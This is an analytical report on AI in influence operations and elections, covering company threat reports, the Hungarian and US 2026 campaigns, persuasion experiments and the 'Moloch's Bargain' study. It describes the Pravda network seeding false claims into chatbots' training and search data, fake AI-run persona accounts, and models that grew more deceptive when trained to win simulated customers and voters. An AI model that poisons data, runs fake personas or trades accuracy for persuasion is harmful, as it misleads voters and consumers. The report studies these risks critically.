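Unlike outside researchers, AI companies can see what operators type into their models. Much of it is office work. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes Chinese operators who generated posts and edited images, but also asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins, help formatting spreadsheets, and polished reports on their own work. Google reported in early 2025 that operators used its Gemini model for research, translation and inventing personas.

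OpenAI rates each operation on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6. Category 1 means that material stayed on one platform and did not spread beyond its first audience, and Category 4 means that it reached mainstream media. These are some of its 2026 ratings:

| Operation | What OpenAI saw operators use ChatGPT for | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese campaign against US data centres | Comments, images | 1 |
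| Campaign defending an alleged Russian cult leader held in Argentina | Articles, comments | Low 4 |
| Russian campaign in Africa | Articles, social media posts | Low 4 |
| Russian campaign in Latin America | Mainly reports to a superior | 5 |

In the Argentine case, one set of instructions called for 20 posts a day from each fake account, but the Facebook posts typically drew fewer than ten reactions. OpenAI thought the operators were trying to create the appearance of engagement more than engagement itself. Both campaigns in Category 4 were rated that high because they got articles onto real news sites. Many of the articles in Africa carried the byline of Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a University of Bergen graduate, but OpenAI could not confirm that he exists.

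The Latin American campaign got the highest rating with the least visible use of AI for content. Its operators ran a fake research centre and hired local people, who apparently did not know they were working for Russians. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that much of the centre's published work seemed to be the employees' original research, although the operators used ChatGPT to forge supposedly leaked documents. An Iranian operation exposed at the same time placed almost 100 articles under false names, according to *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (Bot Mutiny, 2026).

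These ratings have risen. The Decoder noted that none of the operations in OpenAI's first such report, in 2024, got beyond Category 2. A handful of cases is too few to establish a trend, and OpenAI may simply have become better at finding the more capable operators. But the cases suggest a qualification to Kapoor and Narayanan's argument. An editor at a small news site is more likely to accept an article that reads well, so easily produced, fluent writing can sometimes help an operation get its articles distributed. How these editors came to accept the articles is unknown.

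### Why company reports can mislead

A model developer learns about an operation only if the operators use its product and the developer catches them. In one case, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The user later asked it to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without OpenAI's help. The reports described at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and AI models running on the operators' own computers. The refusal may have delayed the operators, but it did not stop them. OpenAI might never have learned that the campaign took place if the user had not asked for help with the reports.

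The same blind spot affects the Latin American case. OpenAI did not see the operators generate much content, but they could have used another company's model. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes OpenAI as only one part of a larger system. Social media companies have the opposite problem, because they see the accounts but not the prompts. When Meta removed 658 Facebook accounts aimed at Romania in early 2025, it could report that most of their comments had drawn no response from real people, but it had much less evidence of how the operators had written them. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) concluded that knowledge of AI's role remains limited, partly because relatively little reporting covers AI-generated activity other than the distribution of content.

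Evidence of success also often comes from operators writing to their bosses, who may want to hear that the money was well spent. Bot Mutiny's account of the Latin American campaign, for example, includes the operators' claims about their own work. The companies have interests too. OpenAI needs data centres, so it might benefit if people saw opposition to them as a foreign plot. It nevertheless gave the Chinese campaign the lowest rating, and PC Gamer's *OpenAI says it busted a shadowy Chinese operation* described the effect as "basically nothing".

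### Accounts that talk back

The most serious objection to the distribution argument is that AI can now hold conversations. A reader commenting on Kapoor and Narayanan's summary of their essay, *Is AI-generated disinformation a threat to democracy?*, pointed out that a model can tailor its message to each person and keep talking to them. Interconnects' *Disinformation with LLMs* likewise argues for studying how language models could change distribution. An account that answers people, joins their groups and wins followers builds its own audience, which a batch of identical posts cannot do.

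In 2025 Anthropic described a commercial service that used its Claude model to run more than 100 fake political accounts for several clients. The operators used Claude to write comments and to determine when each account should comment, like or share. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real ones, far more than in most of the cases OpenAI has described, but no post went viral. The operators seemed to prefer long-term contact to sudden popularity. Anthropic could not show whether the accounts changed anyone's mind.

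A romance scam in Indonesia reached its male targets through paid ads aimed at people interested in golf and yachts. OpenAI thought the ads were a key reason for the response. A chatbot posed as a flirtatious receptionist, and people took over some of the later conversation. The scammers' own messages suggested that they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time. The chatbot made each target cheaper to exploit, but the scammers still had to pay to reach them.

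How much conversation adds to political persuasion depends heavily on how many strangers are willing to talk. Suppose, for illustration, that an account's post changes the mind of one reader in 1,000 and a conversation with the account changes one person in 50. If 10,000 people see the post, it changes ten minds. If one in 100 of them starts a conversation, the conversations change two more. More than one in 20 would have to start a conversation before conversations changed more minds than the post. Persuasion experiments usually recruit their participants, so they can measure the effect of a conversation but not how many people would have started one.

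In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025, published in Science in January 2026), Schroeder, Cha and colleagues expect AI to overcome the limits that held back the Russian accounts of 2016. They define a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying what they say, adapt to people's responses in real time, need little human supervision, and can work across platforms. One operator could run thousands of these personas. The swarm could test many versions of a message, spread the ones that work, and make a fringe opinion look like the majority view.

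Most of this is a forecast. The article describes harms to democracy that "may materialize", and notes that people could respond by moving to smaller communities or relying more on verified news outlets. Its present-day evidence is that language models can shift beliefs in laboratory settings and that deepfakes and fake news sites have appeared in recent campaigns. In Anthropic's case, as in a swarm, the accounts had lasting personas and a model coordinated them, but the operation was far smaller. Nobody has publicly documented thousands of autonomous accounts changing an election or a public debate.

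People can easily repeat forecasts like this as if they were facts. In *The LLM arms race*, Kim (2025) writes that the threat "is no longer passive", cites a study of swarms in support, and states that disinformation has evolved from mass-producing content to coordinated dissemination and interaction. Kim describes what AI agents can do, such as hold individual conversations, but gives no data on any network doing so. However, a good swarm would look like a crowd of ordinary people, so the lack of a documented case is weaker evidence that none exist than it would be for copy-and-paste bots.

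If swarms do work, honest groups will find it hard to match them. Schroeder and colleagues point out that people with good motives cannot deceive, impersonate others or exploit human biases, and that platforms often reward outrage over careful argument. The strategy-stealing assumption clearly fails here. An honest campaign can use openly labelled AI to help supporters write or translate, but it cannot create a fake crowd of its own. Any matching, m, would have to come mostly from detecting and removing swarms.

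So far, AI has clearly produced savings for unscrupulous operators, but it has not been shown to increase their influence over the public. The evidence for the savings is good, while the evidence on influence is thinner because it rests on one strong study of human-run accounts from 2016 and on later counts of views and reactions.

### Writing for chatbots instead of people

An influence operation that attracts few human readers can write for machines instead. The Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, republishes the same articles across hundreds of domains. The sites are awkward to use and get few human visitors, which suggests that their operators are writing for the software that collects text for AI systems. A false claim could reach a chatbot's users if the developer includes it in the text used to train the next model, or if the chatbot finds it while searching the web.

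In an audit by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025, *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools*). Alyukov and colleagues, who audited four chatbots in a study published the same year in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, found that only 5% of answers repeated disinformation. Eight percent referred to Kremlin-linked sites, often with a warning that the source was disputed.

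The audits' results differ partly because they tested different things. NewsGuard chose claims it knew the network had spread, and some of its prompts assumed the claim was true or asked the chatbot to write it up. That is a good test of whether a determined user can get propaganda out of a chatbot. NewsGuard also sells data on false claims to AI companies, which gives it a reason to stress the problem. Alyukov and colleagues concluded that chatbots mostly cited the network's sites on narrow topics that reliable outlets had hardly covered, and found little sign that the network had manipulated the models.

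Test results do not measure how many people have asked chatbots such questions or believed the replies. The tactic is still worth watching because it is extremely cheap and chatbots give it an audience and an appearance of neutrality. Schroeder and colleagues are right that operators appear to be using it already, but that does not show what effect it has. Developers can respond by excluding known sites from training and search, and reliable outlets can fill some of the gaps by covering obscure false claims early, so that chatbots have something else to cite.

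### What defenders have gained and lost

AI has helped defenders detect and investigate influence operations. OpenAI uses its own models to search for suspicious activity more efficiently. More surprisingly, operators who ask a hosted model to edit their work reports give investigators the kind of internal document that once took a leak or a spy to obtain. Investigators lose this access when operators switch to open-weight models.

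Fake accounts on social media are becoming harder to find. Investigators usually look for accounts that behave too similarly to be independent, and AI makes it easy to vary wording, pictures and posting times. A stricter detector would catch more of these accounts, but also more real people who all start posting about the same event. When investigators find a network, platforms respond differently. Bluesky had suspended 65% of Operation Overload's fake accounts when researchers checked, while X had taken "minimal action". Some operators also recover easily from removal. After the BBC exposed DC Weekly, the people behind it quickly set up several similar sites.

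The institutions that used to share information have shrunk. Government Technology reported in 2024 that many social media companies had cut back the teams that handle abuse. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (August 2025) reported that the FBI, the State Department and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, had each cut the offices that exchanged information with companies about foreign operations. It also quoted an investigator who said generative AI had lowered costs enough for many more firms to offer influence operations as a service.

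Researchers have also lost access to data. Eady and colleagues' study depended on downloading more than a billion posts and on a list Twitter published of accounts it had traced to foreign governments. Twitter ended free access to its data in 2023, and in 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool researchers used to follow how posts spread. To find out whether conversational accounts change minds, researchers would have to link survey answers to what people saw in their feeds, as that study did, and would need a platform's cooperation to identify the fake accounts. Without such a study, the public has to rely on what companies choose to report and what operators say about themselves.

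## Comparing election campaigns that used AI freely with those that held back

In two elections in 2026, a side that used AI video heavily lost to one that mostly avoided it. In Hungary in April, the governing party, Fidesz, filled social media with AI video. In the US midterms in November, Republicans and their allies paid for most of the known AI-made ads. The results show that AI video is not enough to win an election, but not how many votes it gained or lost, or whether voters punish this kind of campaigning.

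### What Fidesz and Tisza did in Hungary

Viktor Orbán's Fidesz had governed Hungary for sixteen years when it faced Tisza, a party led by Péter Magyar that had become a serious force only two years earlier. Fidesz told voters that the choice was "war or peace" and that a Tisza government would drag the country into the war in Ukraine. It used AI to make videos depicting that war. In the one that caused the most outrage, a young girl waits for her father to return from the front, and his captors execute him. Political Capital, a Budapest think tank, reports in its study of the campaign that the video had 842,000 views on Fidesz's main Facebook page and 714,000 on the page of its Budapest branch.

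Two days before the vote, the same think tank had published a report on AI video, *Synthetic Influence*. *Synthetic Influence* (Demény, Krekó and colleagues, 2026) found that Fidesz and its proxy organisations used AI video more intensively than any other political actor. Some videos presented Magyar as a servant of Brussels and Ukraine or as mentally unfit, and others warned of pension cuts, higher taxes and conscription under Tisza. The only significant user on the opposition side was a smaller party, the Democratic Coalition, which won no seats.

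Tisza relied on livestreams, longer videos and replies to comments, and talked mostly about living standards, corruption and public services. Its posts got a bigger response than Fidesz's, although Fidesz published two to three times as much on some platforms.

| | Fidesz (Orbán) | Tisza (Magyar) |
|---|---|---|
| Interactions with the 50 most popular Facebook posts, mid-January to mid-March | 2.8 million | 4.8 million |
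| Leader's Facebook posts, 2–9 April | 81 | 61 |
| Share of the domestic party-list vote | 36.3% | 55.8% |
| Seats, out of 199 | 52 | 141 |

In that last full week, Magyar's posts drew about 50% more interactions in total than Orbán's, and about twice as many per post. Tisza won 141 seats, more than the two-thirds majority needed to change the constitution.

Fidesz had also lost its main way of paying to reach an audience. In the first nine months of 2025, Fidesz and its affiliates spent €9.2 million on political ads on Google and Meta, 87% of all such spending in Hungary. Then both companies stopped selling political ads in the European Union, just as making videos had become cheap for Fidesz. AI helped Fidesz's allies get around the ban, because Meta's filter often failed to flag stylised or fictional videos as political. The allies also created new pages just for advertising and relaunched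 ads after Meta had removed them. Political Capital judges that none of this made up for the lost ads.

### Why the Hungarian result is hard to read

Magyar was already ahead by June 2025, eight months before the most notorious video appeared. In a poll that month by the Medián institute, 53% of Hungarians thought he would make a competent prime minister, against 44% for Orbán. A losing campaign has more reason to risk an outrageous video, so heavy AI use could be correlated with defeat even if the videos won votes.

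Political Capital mostly attributes Fidesz's defeat to factors other than AI. Voters had a credible alternative for the first time in years, and Fidesz could no longer persuade them to disregard what they saw in hospitals and shops. Leaked conversations between Hungarian and Russian officials also damaged a party that presented itself as the defender of Hungarian sovereignty. Orbán had won in 2022 with much the same message about war and peace. But by 2026 the share of Hungarians who saw an immediate threat of war had fallen to 29%, from 46% a year earlier, which suggests that the message had become less persuasive, however Fidesz illustrated it.

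The think tank's survey, taken a few weeks before the vote, gives a better idea of how people reacted to the videos. Of those surveyed, 73% had come across manipulative AI content about politics, and 90% thought such content unacceptable. Among those who had seen it, 52% said they had been unsure whether a video was real, and 37% said they had believed a fake. The 37% figure is probably too low, since people who never discovered their mistake could not report it.

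Before the election, Demény and colleagues said these answers confirmed that the videos had a "massive" impact on the campaign. Afterwards, their institute cited the same survey as a sign that the videos had probably not achieved their purpose. The survey is weak evidence for either conclusion. It shows that the videos reached many people, fooled some and annoyed most, but nobody asked the same voters about their choice before and after they saw one. The European Union funded both studies, and Fidesz had campaigned against Brussels, so the studies' counts deserve more trust than their explanations.

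Tisza responded to the attacks without making fakes of its own. Magyar used leaks from inside the Fidesz communications operation to tell voters which smears to expect. Psychologists call this inoculation or prebunking, and many experiments have found that it makes people harder to mislead. In one case, Tisza's supporters had heard so much about an alleged sex video that parts of the pro-government media may have decided it was no longer worth using. In terms of the formula, Tisza raised m by permitted means. But it needed informants, which few opposition parties can count on having.

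Tisza's 19.5-point margin of victory over Fidesz is also large enough to hide any moderate effect of AI videos. Without the videos, Fidesz would still have lost, by 21.5 points if they had moved one voter in 100 from Tisza to Fidesz, or by 17.5 points if they had moved one in 100 the other way.

### Who paid for AI ads in the US midterms

The best count of AI ads in the US comes from the Wesleyan Media Project, a university research group that tracks political advertising. It published its first figures in May in *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026) and updated them in September in *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). The October update appears in Greenwood's *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (2026).

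| Count published | AI ads found | Spending on them | From Republican sponsors | With no AI disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May | 33 | $19.7 million | 70% of ads | 52% |
| 4 September | 164 | just under $80 million | 80% | 69% |
| 15 October | 220 | $137 million | 81% | 73% |

The project found less than $50,000 of spending to promote AI-generated ads in the whole 2024 campaign. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) gave the final total after the vote and said that 90% of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups.

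These figures include only the AI that people could spot. Wesleyan's staff follow news reports, search for disclaimers and look for AI visuals themselves. They are more likely to miss subtle AI ads that have no disclaimer, so the true share without one is probably higher than 73%. The method may also exaggerate the difference between the parties. If Democratic consultants mostly use AI to write scripts or replace stock footage, their ads are less likely to be counted than a Republican deepfake. In a survey of political consultants that Greenwood cites, 83% used AI at work at least once a week, although more Republicans than Democrats used it daily.

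The parties differed in what they were willing to show. *Voters Could See a Flood of AI Political Ads in US Midterms* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reports that Democrats largely avoided fabricated attack videos, betting that voters' worries about such videos would make AI a liability, so their restraint was at least partly tactical. Travis Ridout, who co-directs the Wesleyan project, gives another reason for the difference in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026). He thinks Republican campaigns expected less trouble from their own voters, who had heard their leaders praise the technology.

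### The fake Talaricos in Texas

James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the US Senate in Texas, was among the most deepfaked candidates of the year. In March, the Republican Party's Senate campaign committee released a video of a realistic AI version of him reading out posts he had written years before. Citizens for Sanity, a political group, then published six AI ads in several days. PolitiFact describes one in which he seems to say that "Jesus Christ was a radical feminist". Later, an ad by his Republican opponent, Ken Paxton, showed Talarico writing in a Bible with a crayon and delivering an invented monologue about God and gender.

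These ads differed in how deceptive they were. The first video tells viewers something true about what Talarico wrote, but shows a performance that never happened. Hany Farid, an expert on faked images, told KEYT that hearing a candidate speak such words "lands differently" from reading them, and that he had not noticed the small disclosure when he first watched. Viewers might recognise the crayon as a joke and still believe the monologue. A count of AI ads includes both these ads and harmless uses, such as a generated handshake, so it cannot show whether deception helped.

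In March, strategists and experts thought the ads seemed effective, according to a Reuters story in The Express Tribune (2026). Talarico won in November, in a state where no Democrat had won a statewide race since 1994. NPR's headline was *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026). Republican strategists told NPR that campaigns were still learning how to use AI.

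The headline may be right, but the Republican defeats don't prove it. The president's party nearly always loses House seats in midterm elections, with or without deepfakes. AI ads were also a small part of what voters saw, accounting for about 1% of the nearly $2 billion spent on ads in races for Congress and governor by late May. Money doesn't explain the Republican losses either, at least in the Senate, where pro-Republican advertisers spent $267 million between 28 September and 11 October and pro-Democratic ones spent $196 million, according to Wesleyan Media Project (2026). Paxton spent almost nothing on ads for much of September, when outside groups paid for most of the advertising in the race. His defeat reflects his own campaign and the political conditions that year as much as the AI ads with crayons and Bibles.

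A single election result proves little about whether AI ads work. Paxton lost in November, but he had used an AI ad in the primary, in which he ousted the incumbent Republican senator, John Cornyn (Fortune, 2026). The ad, which he used in February, showed Cornyn dancing with a Democratic congresswoman. The Texas Tribune (2026) noted that it carried a disclaimer at the end and looked obviously artificial.

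### Close races where a fake may have helped

Slovakia's parliamentary election of September 2023 is the election most often cited as a deepfake success. Two days before the vote, during a legally required pause in campaigning, a recording spread in which fake voices of the leader of Progressive Slovakia and a journalist discussed rigging the election. Polls that Demény and colleagues collected from that week had put Robert Fico's party, Smer, 0.5 or 1.5 points ahead of Progressive Slovakia, and Smer won by about five points.

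The gap between the polls and the result is what one would expect if the recording had worked, but it could also be ordinary polling error, and it may include voters who decided late for other reasons. The timing is more instructive, because the pause made it hard for the victims to reply. Little could therefore cancel any gain before people voted.

An Irish case from October 2025 shows a smaller movement in the same direction. Three days before the presidential election, a video appeared in which the leading candidate, Catherine Connolly, seemed to withdraw. Her support was 44% in one poll and 40% in a later one, reported the day before the vote. A four-point difference between two polls can easily be chance. She won with 63% of first preferences, so the video would have had to be many times more effective than the polls suggest to change the outcome.

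Some AI videos do not deceive anyone about who is speaking. Before Indonesia's 2024 election, the Golkar party used AI to make a video of the dictator Suharto endorsing its candidates. Viewers knew that he had died in 2008. Suharto's son-in-law, whom Golkar supported, soon won the presidency (NPR, 2024). If the video helped, it did so through nostalgia, and a rival party with a popular dead leader of its own could have used the same tactic.

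Neither Wesleyan's counts nor Political Capital's surveys compare voters who saw an AI video with similar voters who did not. The next best evidence comes from experiments outside real campaigns.

### How much ads and chatbots persuade

Ordinary political ads have small effects, which limits what to expect from AI ones. *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context...* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) reports on 59 experiments with 34,000 people and 49 ads from the 2016 US campaign. Seeing an ad changed people's choice of candidate by an average of 0.7 percentage points, too little to distinguish reliably from zero.

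Fake videos can damage their targets, but they may not be much more effective than older kinds of fake. In *Do (Microtargeted) Deepfakes Have Real Effects on Political Attitudes?*, Dobber and colleagues (2021) showed Dutch participants a deepfake of a politician, which lowered their opinion of him but not of his party. Barari, Lucas and Munger, in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media and (Sometimes) Real Media*, found that a faked video of a scandal convinced more than 40% of viewers that it had happened. The same invented story worked about as well in text or audio. These experiments suggest that the content of a fake matters more than its medium, but both used older technology than the campaigns of 2026 did, so they may understate how convincing video is now.

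Conversations with AI have larger effects. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Nature, 2025), Lin and colleagues had voters discuss a real election with a chatbot that argued for one of the leading candidates. The participants knew they were talking to AI. They rated their preference on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation.

| Election | Participants | Average movement among voters who leaned the other way |
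|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 2,306 | 3.9 points towards Harris; 1.5 points towards Trump |
| Canada, 2025 | 1,530 | about 10 points |
| Poland, 2025 | 2,118 | about 10 points |

Even the American effect for Harris was about four times as large as those of video ads in earlier presidential campaigns. But most of the people who moved still preferred the candidate they had started with, so a four-point shift on the scale does not mean four votes in every 100.

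In a much larger study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Science, 2025), Hackenburg and colleagues tested what makes a chatbot persuasive. They ran three experiments with 76,977 people in Britain, using 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement, chatted with a model that tried to change their mind, and rated their agreement again. Extra training, in which some models learned to choose the reply most likely to persuade, raised persuasiveness by as much as 51%, and the right instructions raised it by up to 27%. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one percentage point.

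The training result matters most for a deployer with few constraints. With extra training, a small open-weight model persuaded people about as well as a much larger hosted one. A campaign therefore doesn't need a leading developer's cooperation to get a persuasive chatbot, but it needs data on which replies persuade people.

A month later, 36–42% of the original effect remained in the groups that the researchers contacted again. Getting people to talk to a chatbot is the harder problem for a campaign. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a chatbot would cost a campaign $48–$74 for each person persuaded, including the cost of reaching voters, compared with $100 for ordinary campaigning. But it concludes that ordinary methods are still much easier to scale up.

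### Does falsehood persuade, or does it just come along?

Hackenburg and colleagues also checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made. The methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. For example, the most persuasive instruction told a model to fill its arguments with facts and evidence. For one version of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, 78% of claims were accurate under other instructions, compared with 62% under this one. In the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions, nearly a third of the claims were inaccurate.

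The persuasive models made far more factual claims per conversation, and a model that has to produce 20 facts in a few minutes may run out of true ones and begin to invent. People may therefore have responded to the quantity of evidence, with the errors a side effect. This explanation fits the results at least as well as the idea that lying itself works. If lying did work, an honest campaign would be at a permanent disadvantage, because it could not copy the tactic.

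The researchers tested this by telling one model to use made-up information. It made slightly more false claims than a model told to use facts, and it was no more persuasive. This is weak evidence against the idea that false claims persuade people because they are false. The model told to use facts was already fairly inaccurate, and the other model's share of inaccurate claims was only about 2.5 percentage points higher, too small a gap to expect a large difference in persuasiveness.

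Lin and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. Chatbots became much less persuasive when the researchers stopped them from using facts. In all three countries, the chatbots that argued for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims, yet in the US the pro-Trump chatbot was less persuasive than the pro-Harris one. These two chatbots talked to different voters, so the comparison is imperfect, but it shows no sign that inaccuracy made a chatbot more persuasive.

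Falsehoods do seem to help persuade people when the facts offer little support. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), Costello and colleagues had 2,724 Americans talk with GPT-4o about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The model argued either for or against the theory. A version without the usual safeguards raised belief about as much when arguing for the theory as it lowered belief when arguing against it. The standard version did almost as well, so the developer's limits made little difference. When the researchers told the model to use only accurate information, it became much less effective at promoting conspiracy theories.

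How much a campaign loses by being honest therefore depends on the case it has to make. Most parties can find enough true facts about prices, hospitals or their opponents' records to fill a conversation. An honest party can also disclose that its chatbot is AI, because participants in these experiments knew they were talking to an AI and still changed their minds. In ordinary politics, restrained campaigns can match most of the advantage of persuasive AI, but not when a rival's best argument is a false claim, such as an invented crime or a war that nobody is planning.

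### What labels and disapproval do

In a poll for the foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants, 95% of likely voters called it unacceptable to use AI to make a video of an opponent saying something the opponent never said, and 84% objected even to a campaign imitating its own candidate's voice. If people voted accordingly, r would be large enough to stop campaigns from using AI deceptively.

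Voters seem not to punish a party much for using AI deceptively. *Deceptive uses of Artificial Intelligence in elections strengthen support for AI ban* (Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke, 2024) reports a survey and two experiments with a total of 7,635 Americans. People disliked deceptive uses more than other campaign uses of AI, and hearing about them increased support for stopping AI development. But it did not make people think much less of the party responsible. Partisans may dislike a tactic and still prefer the side that uses it. This is the best evidence on backlash, and it suggests that the backlash is small for a party with loyal voters. The experiments did not cover a campaign that voters hear about for a year, as Hungarians did.

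A label on the ad itself does more harm to its maker. Brennen and colleagues at New York University (2024) showed about 1,000 people ads by fictional candidates, some with the AI disclaimers that US states had begun to require. The labels made the candidate behind the ad seem less trustworthy and less appealing. Campaigns that disclose AI use may therefore lose more support than those that hide it, which may be why 73% of the ads had no disclaimer.

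Labels affect arguments much less than they affect ads. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans messages about public policies. The messages changed support by almost ten percentage points on average, whether they were labeled as written by an AI, labeled as written by a human expert, or not labeled at all. This is consistent with the finding on ads, because readers can judge an argument without caring who wrote it, whereas viewers learn from a label on a video of a candidate that the event did not happen and that somebody was willing to fake it.

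Even knowing that a video is fake may not undo the damage to the person in it. Demény and colleagues cite experiments by Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), who showed people deepfakes of someone confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing. Many participants still relied on the confession after a clear warning that the video was fake, including some who believed the warning. So a campaign could lose a little by labelling its deepfake and still hurt its opponent.

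The evidence suggests that free use of AI is more likely to have a small effect on vote share than a large one, and nobody knows whether the effect is usually positive or negative. The persuasion experiments give fairly strong evidence that AI can shift opinions in a conversation, but the evidence that fabricated ads shift votes in a real campaign is weak. A small effect would hardly matter in a landslide such as Hungary's, but it could decide who governs if the race is within a point two days before the vote.

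### The cost of answering a fake

A deepfake can benefit its maker without directly changing any votes if it forces an opponent to talk about the wrong subject. Ridout warned that candidates may spend more time fighting misinformation and less on their own plans, and an expert told PolitiFact much the same. The burden is also greater for the target than for the maker. Citizens for Sanity could publish six ads within days and did not have to answer questions about them, while Talarico had to decide each time whether a denial would spread the fake further.

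Targets can sometimes use an attack against the attacker. Talarico called the ads lies and pointed to his attempts to ban deepfakes by law. The Bulwark's *How to Counter the GOP’s AI Psyops* argues that such ads work only if voters never see the real candidate, and that Talarico's many genuine videos undercut them. This is an opinion piece by people who wanted Talarico to win, but Magyar's livestreams may have helped him in the same way. A little-known candidate for a state legislature has no such footage and often no staff to film it.

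Fidesz failed to control the agenda. Fewer Hungarians feared war at the end of its campaign than a year before, and the election became a vote on Orbán's record. But Tisza had to spend effort predicting and exposing smears, and nobody has measured how much. Fabricated ads probably help a campaign most reliably by using up its opponent's time and money, but the evidence for this consists of anecdotes and experts' judgement. Campaigns could provide better evidence fairly easily by recording the staff hours and ad money they spend on each reply.

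### Doubt about real footage

Fakes also make it easier for politicians to dismiss genuine recordings as fabricated, a benefit researchers call the liar's dividend. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports five experiments on it with more than 15,000 American adults. Politicians who falsely claimed that a true story about a scandal was misinformation recovered some support if the story was in text, but mostly did not if it was on video. The experiments took place before realistic AI video became common, and voters who have since seen convincing fakes, such as the video of Talarico with a crayon, may be readier to accept such a denial.

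Warnings can make this worse. Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow, in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (2022), found that warning people about deepfakes did not help them identify the fakes but made them doubt real political videos. In Hungary, half of those who had seen AI content had already been unsure what was real. Ridout fears that voters will decide not to believe anything, and a researcher who spoke to NPR after the 2024 elections thought some people had "just started to give up".

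The evidence that fakes spread doubt comes mostly from surveys and experiments, but it is stronger than the evidence that they win votes. FiftyPlusOne, a polling site, points out that once AI ads have eroded trust, voters may be less likely to believe a later, more credible ad that makes the same claim. A party that fakes an opponent's words in March may find that voters dismiss a genuine recording in October. An opponent that refuses to make fakes faces the same problem. The politicians who gain are those with something true to deny, whether or not they have used AI.

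## Testing whether commerce rewards or punishes restraint

Commerce should punish deception faster than politics does, provided that customers notice it and mind. Most businesses need customers to come back, whereas a candidate needs someone's vote once every few years. A 2025 experiment offers only weak evidence that competing for customers instead makes AI less honest, because the effect on sales pitches was tiny. Better evidence that competition rewards rule-breaking comes from garages that test cars for air pollution, where the customers want the rules broken.

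### What "Moloch's Bargain" measured

In *Moloch's Bargain*, named after Alexander's essay, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users, then checked whether the models had become less honest. They used two small open-weight models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In the sales test, a model read the Amazon description of an electronics product and wrote a one-paragraph pitch. Its instructions were to encourage customers to buy "while staying true to the provided description".

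GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, played 20 customers, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Each customer read two pitches, commented on them and chose one. El and Zou then trained the models in two ways. In rejection fine-tuning, a model learned to imitate the pitch that most customers preferred and the reasoning it had written before that pitch. In text feedback, it also learned to predict the customers' comments.

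El and Zou measured success by matching each trained model against its untrained version on 1,024 new products. These contests involved no real purchases. Two equally good models would each win half, so the "6.3% increase in sales" means that a trained model won 56.3% of the contests. They measured deception by having the larger GPT-4o judge whether each pitch involved conduct that would probably count as unfair or deceptive under US consumer law. People who checked 20 of these judgements agreed with 18.

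| Model and training | Contests won against untrained version | Pitches flagged before training | Pitches flagged after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Llama, text feedback | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Qwen, text feedback | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |

The study's summary pairs the 6.3% increase in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The 14% is the relative increase from 2.28% to 2.60% of pitches, or about three more in 1,024. GPT-4o judged each set of pitches three times, and the whole increase comes from the first round, when it flagged 18 of the untrained Llama's pitches and 28 of those written after training with text feedback. In each of the other two rounds, it flagged 26 pitches in both sets.

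El and Zou got a clearer result when they repeated the test with customers described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. GPT-4o flagged 22 to 29 of Llama's pitches before text-feedback training and 33 to 41 afterwards. Training for that audience probably made Llama slightly less honest.

The election results also combine figures from different models. The reported 4.9% gain in votes comes from Llama, while the 22.3% increase in disinformation and 12.5% increase in populist language come from Qwen. Qwen gained only 2.4 points in votes with that training. The reported social media figures do come from the same model. After text feedback, Qwen won 57.5% of contests for likes, and the share of its posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. Llama also won more likes, but its disinformation fell from 7.8% to 5.5%.

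"Disinformation" here meant any figure that did not appear in the source text. That would include a true number that the model added, but not a false claim without numbers. The average increase in election disinformation disappeared with the second audience.

### Why lying probably did not win the sales

By a rough calculation, deception can explain only a small part of Llama's gain. After text feedback, Llama won 55.9% of its contests, 5.9 points above an even split. GPT-4o flagged 2.6% of its pitches as deceptive. Even if deception had raised the chance of winning from 50% to 100% for each of those pitches, it would have added only 1.3 points. The rest of the gain must have come from pitches that GPT-4o did not flag, although some of these may have contained vague boasts such as "high-quality materials". Qwen's results also suggest that deception helped little. Qwen won almost no extra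 contests after rejection fine-tuning, although its rate of deceptive pitches rose by more than half.

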